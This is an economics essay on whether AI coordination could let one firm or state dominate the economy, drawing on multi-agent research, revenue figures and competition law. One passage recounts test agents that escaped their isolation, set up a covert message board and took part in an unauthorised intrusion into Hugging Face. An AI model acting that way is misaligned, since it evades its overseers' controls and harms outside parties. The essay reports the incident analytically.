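AI copies in different places can't share information instantly. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message from London to Sydney takes at least 85 milliseconds. Trading software reacts much faster than that, which is why some trading firms put their computers next to the exchange. A central AI in London couldn't direct trades in Sydney at that speed. But few decisions on a farm or in a shipyard have to be made within a tenth of a second, and where the delay does matter, the firm could let a local copy decide without splitting into separate firms.

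Keeping the copies informed could be more expensive. Shah pointed out in 2019 that different copies would have different information and that spreading it across the whole system might be costly. Dai thought this would cost much less than having people with different aims hide information from each other. In the discussion of *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right*, one objection to relying on a single brilliant model is that it can consider only a limited amount of text at once and that the budget for running it is also limited.

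The copies may also become less alike as they work with different instructions, memories and tools. The essay *Why Coase needs Hayek* argues that markets work for people because prices reveal private knowledge, whereas a model is effectively the same each time someone starts it. But it predicts that markets will become necessary once models keep learning on the job. Patel's proposal for a central AI that absorbs what every copy learns would remove that need if it worked, so the disagreement is partly about how easily developers could merge what the copies learned.

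When something happens that no contract covers, a single owner can decide what to do, while independent firms have to renegotiate. But independent firms are more likely to have prepared for different futures. If a dozen carmakers have developed different battery designs and a mineral becomes scarce, some of them may already have a design that doesn't need it. A single firm could also develop a dozen designs, but it would have to keep paying for the ones it considered least promising.

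A merger can't stop a firm and the people outside it from hiding information from each other. Dai gives the example of a monopolist who wants to charge each buyer just under what the product is worth to them. Buyers won't reveal that figure, because an honest answer would raise their price. Suppose a product costs £20 to make and two buyers value it at £100 and £50. If the seller must charge both the same price, it earns £80 by charging £100 and £60 by charging £50, so it charges £100. The second buyer goes without, although he would have paid £30 more than the product cost to make.

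AI could help the seller estimate what each buyer would pay, but Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers' own agents to withhold information strategically. Small firms face the same problem, but a buyer who dislikes one seller's price is better off when there are others to try. Hidden information therefore reduces what one firm could gain by running everything, but it doesn't give many small firms an advantage in production.

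Identical copies can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose five companies test the same new drug, and each has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous side effect. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. Five copies of one AI that analyse the same data in the same way could all miss it 10% of the time, and adding more copies would not lower that rate.

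*Why Coase needs Hayek* illustrates the value of different models with a small experiment that compared three ways of organising AI systems on 15 tasks. Three models that bid for each task scored an average of 7.2 out of 10 at a total cost of $1.34. A strong model working alone also scored 7.2 but cost $1.69, while a lead model that divided the work among three others scored 6.7 and cost $5.33. On one probability problem, only the bidding system got the right answer. The essay suggests that bidding helps on such problems because another model can try after the first one fails. The single model did better on coding, though, and 15 handwritten tasks are too few to show which arrangement is best in general.

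One firm could get some of the same benefit by using several different models. But Dai's argument relied on copies of one AI that can trust each other. A firm that mixed models to avoid shared mistakes would have to check each model's aims separately, and it would need a way to decide which model to follow when they disagreed.

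## How well AI systems and large firms coordinate now

The argument that one firm could come to own and run the economy depends on AI copies working together much better than people do. Researchers have begun to test this by comparing how a single AI agent and a team of agents perform on the same task. Most of these agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

### Teams against single agents

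In *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?*, Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular software frameworks for running teams of AI agents. The teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the system. Cemri and colleagues also read records of the agents' work and sorted the failures into 14 types. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, about 42% of the failures came from how people had set up the team, for example with unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% arose between the agents, for example when two of them worked from conflicting assumptions. The rest came from poor checking of the finished work.

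Many of the failures had causes other than poor coordination, and a single agent would also have failed some of the tasks, so the failure rates don't measure how badly the agents coordinated. Comparing the teams with single agents is more useful, and the teams' advantage was often minimal. Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models alone would solve the problem. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they point out that organisations of sophisticated people can also fail badly if their structure is flawed.

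Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, using a single agent and four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. In a decentralised team, the agents exchanged messages with each other. In a centralised team, a lead agent directed the others and checked their work. The fourth kind had a lead agent but also let the other agents message each other. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total amount of computation, so the members of a team had to share the amount that a single agent could use alone.

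The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a centralised team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In web browsing, a decentralised team scored 9.2% higher. But on planning tasks in a game, where each step limits what can come next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. These are relative changes, so if a single agent had completed 50 of 100 planning tasks, the teams would have completed between 15 and about 30.

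The 70% loss came from the independent team, whose members didn't exchange messages, so miscommunication can't explain it. More likely, each agent had too little computing power to work through a whole plan. A growing firm could give each new AI copy its own full computing budget. The planning results are therefore better evidence about how to use a fixed computing budget than about whether a larger firm would become less productive.

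Kim and colleagues also measured how far individual mistakes spread. Centralised teams amplified errors by a factor of 4.4, compared with 17.2 for independent teams, because the lead agent caught some mistakes before they reached the final result. This favours having something like a head office, although a customer who buys from separate firms can also check their work.

Teams of AI agents tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. Better models will pass that mark on more of today's tasks, but their users will also give them harder ones. The 45% figure is rough because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

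The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a similar result from tests of four models and five team designs on two sets of multi-step reasoning problems. When given the same amount of computing, a single agent was almost always best or tied for best. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2026), who found that single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at a much lower cost.

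The models in the 2025 experiments are now well behind the best available. Kim and colleagues found that their ranking of team designs held up on leading models they had left out of the original analysis, but all the designs could have improved without changing the ranking.

### More agents or more thinking

*Swarm scaling* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares using extra computing power to run more agents with using it to let one agent reason for longer. *Organizing Intelligence* reports his estimate that a team's output grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the team would raise its output by 39% to 60% and reduce output per agent by 20% to 30%. A hundred agents would produce between 9 and 23 times as much as one. Adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer.

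This estimate leaves out speed, one of the main reasons to use a team. Ten agents may be worth paying for if they finish in a day what would take one agent a week, even if they use more computing power in total.

The comparison may also change for very long tasks. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ord notes that the usual measurements stop before agents reach such limits. Past its limit, an agent has to work from a compressed summary of its earlier reasoning, much as team members have to rely on summaries of each other's work. He thinks large teams may become competitive on such tasks, though he finds the effect hard to determine.

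Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, show why extra agents can add so little. If *N* agents tend to give the same answers, together they provide only as much independent evidence as a smaller number of agents:

*N*_effective = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

*ρ* measures how closely the agents agree, from 0 if their answers are independent to 1 if they are always identical. If *ρ* is 0.5, 30 agents are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and even a million would be worth less than two.

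Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly using small open models, on exam questions and maths problems. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing the others' answers. On the hard exam questions, the agents agreed almost completely before seeing each other's answers, and 30 of them produced no more variety than one. Their first answers varied more on the maths problems, but discussion raised *ρ* from 0.51 to 0.78. By a related measure of variety, 30 agents were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones after discussion, compared with about six when each saw only its own earlier answers.

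In another version, the agents saw answers to unrelated questions instead of their teammates' answers. On the maths problems, this helped about as much as rereading their own work, which suggests that the benefit of "debate" came mostly from taking a second look. Mixing three different models in one team reduced the overlap, consistent with the earlier concern that identical copies make the same mistakes.

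But every agent in these experiments answered the same question, while workers in a firm do different jobs. Agreement makes a panel of voters less useful, but a team building one product must follow the same plan. The experiments are good evidence against using many copies as independent checks on each other and weaker evidence about how well copies could divide up work.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, discussed more recent models in a September 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. *Organizing Intelligence* reports that he attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to agents working together, and the rest to single agents that can handle long tasks. He also said that agents that train together easily settle into working separately instead of dividing up the task. Brown has seen unpublished work, but his figure is a judgement, not a measurement.

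Developers have good reasons to keep working on teams of AI agents. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that parallel work is faster and can use memory more efficiently. If a task has five independent parts that each require 100,000 tokens of reasoning, one agent working through them in order would hold 500,000 tokens in memory by the end, most of them irrelevant to the part it was working on. Five agents would hold only 100,000 each. Epoch AI adds that cost is an obstacle to using such teams widely.

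### Thousands of agents at once

Companies already run far more agents than these experiments did. In 2026, one engineer reportedly spent 11 days supervising about 50 AI workflows as they rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in the programming language Rust. Anthropic says it runs roughly 30,000 agents at once.

Running many agents side by side doesn't show that they coordinate. If each agent fixes a separate software bug, the number of repairs rises in proportion to the number of agents because the jobs are independent. Three hundred companies with 100 agents each would fix as many bugs as one firm with 30,000. The large firm has an advantage only if its agents can do something together that the 300 companies could not.

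Rewriting a large program takes some coordination because the parts have to fit together, but the old program already defines what each new part must do, and engineers can compare the two versions to find mistakes. Designing a new product would be a harder test for fifty workflows, because they would have to agree on what each part must do and how to check it. In the Bun project, a person was also available to settle conflicts.

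AI agents have organised themselves on a large scale at least once, against their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Organizing Intelligence* recounts that the agents found a shared store of software packages and used it to create a message board. They exchanged about 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

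The incident shows that hundreds of agents can act together without a manager. But they organised around false beliefs about how the test would be graded instead of doing the work they had been given, which is less encouraging for someone who wants to run a company with them. Dai's argument depends on copies coordinating on what the chief executive wants. If they coordinated well on something else, a large firm would be harder to control than one staffed by people who disagree with each other.

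### What earlier information technology did to firms

Computers and telecommunications have made large organisations cheaper to run for decades, so their history is a partial test of the larger argument. An early study, *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Thomas Malone and colleagues, 1994), found that firms in US industries that invested more in information technology tended to have fewer employees in later years. Coase's rule could explain this if computers had reduced the cost of buying from outside more than the cost of organising work inside.

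The largest firms' share of sales later rose in most US industries, according to *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues, 2020), which used census data from 1982 to 2012. The rise of the national retail chains that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe is an especially large example. The two findings are compatible, because a firm with good software can sell much more without hiring many more people.

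Information technology is only one possible cause of this concentration. Autor and colleagues argue that customers have become more willing to switch to the most productive firms, partly because of global competition and easier price comparison. Other economists blame weak enforcement of competition law, which allowed large firms to buy their rivals. James Bessen's *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020) gives more direct evidence for the role of computers. He found that concentration rose more in industries where firms relied more on software developed for their own use. It is hard to tell how far this software made firms large and how far firms could afford it only because they were already large.

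National figures can also mislead about local competition. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter (2021) found in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* that many local markets had become less concentrated while the same industries became more concentrated nationally. If a national chain opens a branch in a town with three shops and all three survive, the town now has four shops, even though the chain's share of national sales has risen.

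All of these studies are about concentration within industries, and the largest retailers have not taken over steelmaking or dentistry. Better information technology has helped some firms grow very large in businesses they already understood. This is some evidence that firms could grow larger, but much weaker evidence that one firm could run the whole economy.

### AI adoption and the size of firms

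The evidence on AI itself is also mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues followed US companies through the 2010s. Those that invested more in AI staff grew faster, especially if they were already large, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated. AI in those years usually required specialist employees and a lot of company data, which favoured large firms, whereas a small business can now rent a capable general model by the month.

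*Organizing Intelligence* reviews research from 2025 and 2026 that links AI use to smaller startups and teams. Startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other startups of the same age and have fewer layers of management. Their share of managers and entry-level workers is also about 15% lower. Software developers who use AI work in smaller groups. Established companies that adopt AI seem to move people out of routine roles without reducing their total workforce.

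A smaller staff doesn't necessarily mean a smaller firm. A startup with 15 employees and 1,000 agents may get more done than one with 20 employees and no agents, so *Organizing Intelligence* recommends counting the computing power that a firm rents for its agents along with its employees. The founders who build companies around AI may also differ from other founders in ways that affect hiring. These studies measure staffing, not market share, so they don't show whether recent AI has made industries more or less concentrated.

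Today's small AI startups are consistent both with many firms remaining and with one firm later taking over. *Organizing Intelligence* presents a model in which AI that gets better at individual tasks can make firms smaller at first, because fewer workers can do the same job. In the model, firms grow suddenly only when AI becomes good enough at coordination.

### Measuring the threshold

*Organizing Intelligence* proposes a way to measure how close AI is to the coordination threshold, above which a larger firm always produces more per member. It would track how total output changes with the number of identical copies while each copy's computing budget stays the same. Kim and colleagues and the Stanford researchers instead kept the whole team's budget the same. If 100 copies produce 100 units and 1,000 copies produce 900, the larger team produces less per copy. If the 1,000 copies produce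 1,100, the larger team produces more per copy, and the exponent that Ord put at 0.48 to 0.68 would be above 1 over that range.

A test with small teams could mislead, because even workers who coordinate poorly gain at first from dividing the work. In the model's simplest example, a person produces 3.6 units alone, 5.0 in a firm of six and 4.8 in a firm of twelve. A researcher who stopped at six would conclude that larger firms are always better. A convincing test would need to show output per AI copy still rising among hundreds or thousands of copies.

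The task also needs parts that depend on each other, since a set of unrelated jobs would give an exponent of about 1 however badly the copies coordinated. It can't have a maximum score, as most benchmarks do, because a team that reaches 100% can't show that it could have done more. Designing and improving a large piece of software might work, if the researchers could agree on how to value the result.

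They would have to repeat the test often, because small improvements in coordination have large effects near the threshold. In the same example, the best size for a firm is 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1, where *c* is how well its members coordinate. The threshold is at *c* = 1. Raising *c* from 0.75 to 0.95 increases the best size from 6 members to 34, and raising it to 0.99 increases the best size to 174. The 1.75 is arbitrary, but the steep rise near the threshold doesn't depend on it.

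Crossing the threshold would show that a larger team produces more per copy than a smaller one working alone, but not that the team has to belong to one firm, since separate firms can also work together by contract. To test whether it does, researchers could give 1,000 copies the same project twice, first as one organisation under a single head office and then as ten organisations of 100 copies that buy from each other. The case that one firm would come to dominate would be much stronger if the single organisation produced more and its lead grew when they repeated the test with 10,000 copies.

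## Whether one AI developer could outgrow its rivals and governments

If AI copies crossed the coordination threshold, every developer with a good enough model could run a very large firm. The economy might then have four or five such firms instead of one. To direct most production, a single firm would have to pull ahead of the other developers, stay ahead while it expanded into the rest of the economy, and do both before a government stopped it.

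### How a lead could grow

Training is a fixed cost, which favours the developer with more customers. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on training. One has 20 million customers and must recover $500 from each, while the other has 5 million and must recover $2,000 from each. The larger developer can charge less or spend the difference on a better model, and either would bring it more customers.

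Revenue also pays for the next model's compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI. Amodei illustrated this with simplified figures in Patel's early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A model that cost $1 billion to train last year earns $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But the developer is also spending $10 billion on the next model. It therefore loses money overall, and investors cover the loss because they expect the next model to earn far more. Investors will usually give more to the developer that is already selling the most.

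Amodei doesn't expect AI development to end in a monopoly, because extra training compute brings smaller and smaller improvements. He thinks a developer with $100 billion of compute would get only a slightly better model by spending $70 billion of it on training instead of $50 billion. He predicts that three or four developers will survive, as in cloud computing, where high entry costs keep newcomers out but no company has driven out the others. He contrasts this with Facebook, which grew dominant because each new user made it more useful to everyone else. As the head of a leading developer, Amodei has an interest in playing down monopoly, and he remarked that his lawyers never want him to say the word. But cloud computing is a fair comparison for an industry with high fixed costs and several well-funded competitors.

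The comparison is weaker if AI takes over AI research. A developer could then use each model to build a better one, taking less time with each generation. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 19% more capable. If capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's AI eight times as capable.

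### From countries to companies

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this reasoning to national economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* Two countries growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But AGI could let a country turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, so its growth rate would keep rising. Suppose one country produces 50% more than another and both follow the same accelerating path. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the larger country is 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The larger country then produces 128 times as much as the smaller one, or more than 99% of their combined output.

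Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much. It also considers several obstacles that a country trying to outgrow the rest would face even if growth did speed up. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. No country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, a Dutch company, the United States would have to rediscover how to make the most advanced chipmaking machines. Countries that are behind can also copy what the leader had to invent. Forethought considers copying the most serious obstacle, and concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

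A company would start from a much worse position than a country. Anthropic's sales in late 2026 were running at less than 0.1% of world output, and it depended on other companies for its chips, its electricity and nearly all its income. Forethought thinks that copying by rivals would be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company can decide as a unit what to sell, whereas thousands of American businesses would each want to sell abroad. That seems doubtful for a developer that still needs revenue. Selling access to a model lets rivals train their own models on its answers, but ending those sales would cut off the income that pays for compute. The developer could keep the model to itself and sell what the model invents, such as drugs or machines, but then it would need laboratories and factories.

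Forethought has calculated how fast a company would have to grow to own more physical capital than the rest of the world. In its scenario, the company has a monopoly on the best AI, and with it nearly all the world's cognitive work. It also owns $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If a rival would catch up in nine months, the company's factories and robots would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought had estimated elsewhere that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and it would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. Forethought considers the whole scenario unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". It later added that the company might first go through a burst of rapid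 software improvement, which would make faster doubling easier to believe.

An AI developer would find it hard to raise even the first $1 trillion. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the largest ever, raised $107.3 billion together with a private sale of shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

The other route to dominance that Forethought describes is to claim resources that nobody owns, above all the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. A company would need a government's help with this too, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for authorising and supervising what their companies do in space.

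### What tenfold growth would require

Anthropic's growth makes it seem less remote that one company could outgrow the economy. Its revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. More recent figures are usually run rates, which scale current revenue up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in May 2026. Kahn relays a report from unnamed sources that it had reached $65 billion by August, and the company put it at $81 billion on 31 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic calculates its run rate from 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions, using internal data that no outsider has verified.

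Growth in the run rate slowed from about 39% a month between the end of 2025 and May to about 11% a month between May and October. But the monthly figures are erratic. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, argued in mid-October that revenue had barely grown since July, but the run rate rose by $10 billion that month.

The table extends the October run rate at three growth rates: Anthropic's yearly growth from 2023 to 2025, its growth from May to October 2026, and financial analysts' average forecast for 2027. The third comes from *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German site for investors. The last column uses Forethought's round figure of $100 trillion for world output, half of which is $50 trillion.

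| Growth per year | Run rate in October 2029 | Years until the run rate reaches $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $81 trillion | 2.8 |
| 3.7 times | $4.1 trillion | 4.9 |
| 2.3 times | $1.0 trillion | 7.7 |

The top row can't be right, for reasons that also apply to the other two rows, though they take longer to matter there. One is that revenue isn't the same as output. Economists measure a firm's contribution to output by its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. A baker who sells $100 of bread made from $60 of flour adds $40. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. If it bought all its compute from other companies, its value added was at most 41% of its revenue. At that ratio, sales of $81 trillion would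 mean about $33 trillion of output, and chipmakers, power stations and cloud companies would have produced much of the rest.

A developer's revenue is also limited by what its customers can pay. A law firm will pay $1 million a year for AI only if using it saves or earns the firm at least that much. Patel put the world's total wages at about $50 trillion a year, so a developer that replaced every worker at the same total cost, with no competitors, would take in about that much. It could earn much more only if AI made the economy larger, and its customers would want to keep some of that gain. Amodei told Patel that tenfold growth couldn't go on forever, because "The GDP is only so large." He expects AI to raise economic growth to between 10% and 20% a year, which is extremely fast but far below the 900% a year that tenfold growth represents.

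The shortage of chips and power is a tighter limit. Amodei estimated, doing the sums in his head, that the AI industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and around 300 gigawatts in 2029, with each gigawatt costing $10 billion to $15 billion a year. The whole industry's compute would then cost at most $4.5 trillion a year. At $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute, a run rate of $81 trillion would take about $48 trillion of compute, more than ten times Amodei's figure for the whole industry. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) reports that Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter because the shortage forced it to buy computing hardware at a premium.

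Developers also have to order data centres a year or two before they know how much they will sell. Amodei said that if he bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. A sensible developer therefore orders less than it would need if everything went well, and grows more slowly than its technology might allow. Even so, Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and must pay for some of that capacity whether or not it uses it.

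### Leads that changed hands

So far, developers have not held their leads for long. OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic earned more in the second quarter of 2026 ($11.6 billion against a reported $6.7 billion) and in the third ($17 billion against about $10 billion). OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so its figures come from press reports, which can be badly wrong. One report in September put its annualized revenue at $70 billion when the true figure was about $50 billion, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) describes no growth over the next two months.

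Some customers switch even faster than these totals suggest. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal chart comparing what businesses spent on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. OpenAI's share rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after it released GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s by early December. OpenRouter's customers can change models unusually easily, so the chart probably exaggerates how quickly a bank or a hospital would switch. But if a better model wins customers for only a few months, its developer has little time to turn its lead into a lasting advantage.

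Competition also reduces the value of a lead. A customer with several good models to choose from won't pay much more than the next-best one costs. OpenAI began cutting its prices in June to defend its market share. If a developer halves its price and sells twice as much, its revenue stays the same but its compute use doubles, unless the model has also become cheaper to run.

All of this happened while people still directed most AI research, so it is limited evidence about what would happen once AI did the research itself. The first developer to automate research could find ways to get more from the chips it already had, so compute would limit it less. Its lead might then grow large before any rival automated its own research.

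Several things could still hold a leading developer back. Both human and AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. A rival a few months behind would also soon have automated research. Patel pointed out that few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI algorithms. Amodei raised the possibility that AI able to build other AI would spread that ability through the economy and leave no company with a lasting advantage. The outcome depends on whether the leader can keep its methods secret long enough to build something rivals can't copy, such as a large stock of factories.

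The leader might also choose to slow down. When Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). A leader could lose its lead to a less careful rival if it kept such a promise, or lose control of its own AI if it didn't. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that using AI to speed up its research might make its models advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

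### Coalitions and competition law

A company that began to outgrow its rivals would give them a reason to work together. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay from August 2026, argues that one firm or state can become dominant only if it reaches a self-sustaining level of power before the others can recognise the threat, agree on a response and carry it out. Napoleon won while he moved faster than his enemies could unite, and lost once his expansion slowed. The essay suggests that an AI developer's yearly revenue might grow from about $10 billion to tens of trillions in less than four years, which could be too fast for a coalition to form and act. It argues that a single winner would be much less likely if the same change took ten years.

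The essay proposes revenue growth as one way to judge whether a company is moving fast enough to outgrow its rivals, and treats the rise in Anthropic's revenue run rate from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months as an early sign. Over the next five months, the run rate rose by nearly as many dollars, but the percentage increase fell from more than 400% to 72%. By the essay's measure, Anthropic looked less likely to outgrow its rivals in the autumn than in the summer.

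The essay cites a price war started by Meta and large AI companies' joint support for open-weight models as early signs of a coalition. But a coalition's members often want different things. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, and Mint notes that both, like Microsoft, are also its customers, distributors and competitors. They supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so they could do a great deal to slow it down, but this would reduce the value of their own shares and lose them one of their biggest customers. Each smaller company would like others to restrain the leader while it kept using the best model.

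US competition law does little to stop a company that simply grows. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market, but in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished this from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A developer that won nearly every customer because it had the best model would not have broken the law, though it might if it kept them through contracts that shut out competitors. Forethought suggests that a leader could protect its position by buying most of the world's AI chips. This would be harder to prosecute, because a company may buy the chips it needs, and prosecutors would have to show that it was trying to deprive its rivals of them.

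US courts and regulators also apply antitrust law one market at a time. Courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market's sales, so a firm with 40% of sales in every industry could direct 40% of production without being found a monopolist in any of them. Regulators can block a merger that may substantially reduce competition, but a café chain and a shipyard don't compete, so regulators would have little reason to stop one firm from buying both. Existing law therefore protects better against one company dominating AI than against that company spreading into unrelated industries.

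Antitrust enforcement is also slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and decided on remedies in September 2025, which did not include selling its Chrome browser. A company that doubled in size every year would grow about thirtyfold between the lawsuit and the remedies. Judges can order a company to stop a practice while a case continues, and Congress can pass new laws, but someone would have to recognise the danger early for either to happen in time.

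### Why the single owner might be a state

Governments have faster ways to restrain a developer, and they seem able to take away its customers without owning any of it. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Kahn reports that this helped prompt the British government to study what losing access to the best American models would cost. After Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for foreign adversaries. Anthropic said the decision could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

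The developer also has some power in such disputes, because the government may need its model. The August essay on escape velocity claims that Anthropic prevailed in its conflicts with the US government largely because its technology was indispensable. But those disputes were over military use and access to models. The government would have a much stronger reason to act against a company that threatened to take over most production.

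Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) examines whether the first organisation to build AGI could end up with the powers of a world government. It considers a private company less likely to do so than a state or group of states, because the company's own government starts with far more military and police power, can monitor the company, and can seize it. Forethought expects that a government would step in once it understood what was at stake, and that the resulting state project would be hasty.

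A large state would also face fewer obstacles than a company. It could exempt itself from competition law and ban exports that would help foreign rivals catch up. It would also start with a whole national economy instead of a fraction of 1% of world output. As Dai suggested, it might even nationalise the rest of its economy to gain the advantages of running everything with copies of one AI.

That step is less certain than the seizure of a single developer. A government could take over an AI company and leave bakeries and shipyards in private hands, then use taxes, regulation and contracts to get much of what it wanted from them. Governments already buy most of their weapons from private companies. Dai's argument would give a state reason to go further only if central direction produced much more, which nobody has yet shown.

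State ownership would also stop at the border unless one country came to dominate the others. Forethought notes that rival governments could try to get access to the leader's model by threatening war or withholding parts that chipmakers need. If they succeeded, each large country might end up with one giant producer of its own, and those producers would still have to trade or compete with each other.

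A company's best chance of outgrowing a government would be to grow before the government was ready to respond. In the comments on the August essay, its author agreed that the faster the change, the more likely a company is to win. Forethought's work on outgrowing the world describes how a company might gain time by lobbying, fighting cases in court and making officials depend on its services. A government that relied on the company's AI for defence and tax collection would take a serious risk by seizing the company.

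A government that seized the company might still not control its AI. Forethought expects that a privately built AGI would by default obey the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. A government that took over the data centres would also have to change whom the AI obeyed, and it might need the company's engineers to do that. If no developer has a clear lead, the August essay predicts that power will go to parts of the US government together with a few groups of developers. Officials could then hold legal title to the AI while the people who built it made many of the decisions.

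## Who would own the dominant firm

One person, fund or government could come to own most of an economy even if thousands of firms went on competing in it. An investor with shares in all of them would only need to earn a higher return, year after year, than other people earned on their savings. So far, the need for people to work with machines has kept this process in check, but AI could remove that need.

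### When income follows capital

Capital is everything productive apart from people's labour, such as machines, buildings and software. About 60% of income now goes to workers as wages, and most of the rest goes to the owners of capital. Suppose a town has 100 sewing machines, and each earns its owner £10 a day, for a total of £1,000. If the owners buy another 100 but there are too few tailors to run them, each machine might earn only £4. The owners' total income would then fall to £800, while the tailors could ask for higher pay. If the machines could run themselves, each might still earn £9, and the owners would take £1,800.

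In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel expect AI and robots to move the whole economy from the first case to the second. Their essay starts from Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so wealth concentrates without limit unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs stop it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when extra machines made workers more valuable, but will probably be right once machines can run without workers.

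People already own very unequal amounts of capital. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the listed shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in housing, and Trammell and Patel expect automation to add little to the value of an ordinary family house.

Inequality would settle at a very high level if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same share of their income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising instead, because some people will save more than others and the rich can invest in private companies that small savers can't buy into. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

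Anthropic's listing in November 2026 opened part of this market. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* describes it as ordinary investors' first chance to invest directly in a stand-alone AI giant. But the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the gains up to that point had already gone to its founders, employees and private backers. Those backers included Amazon and Google, so people with index funds that held either company had a small indirect stake.

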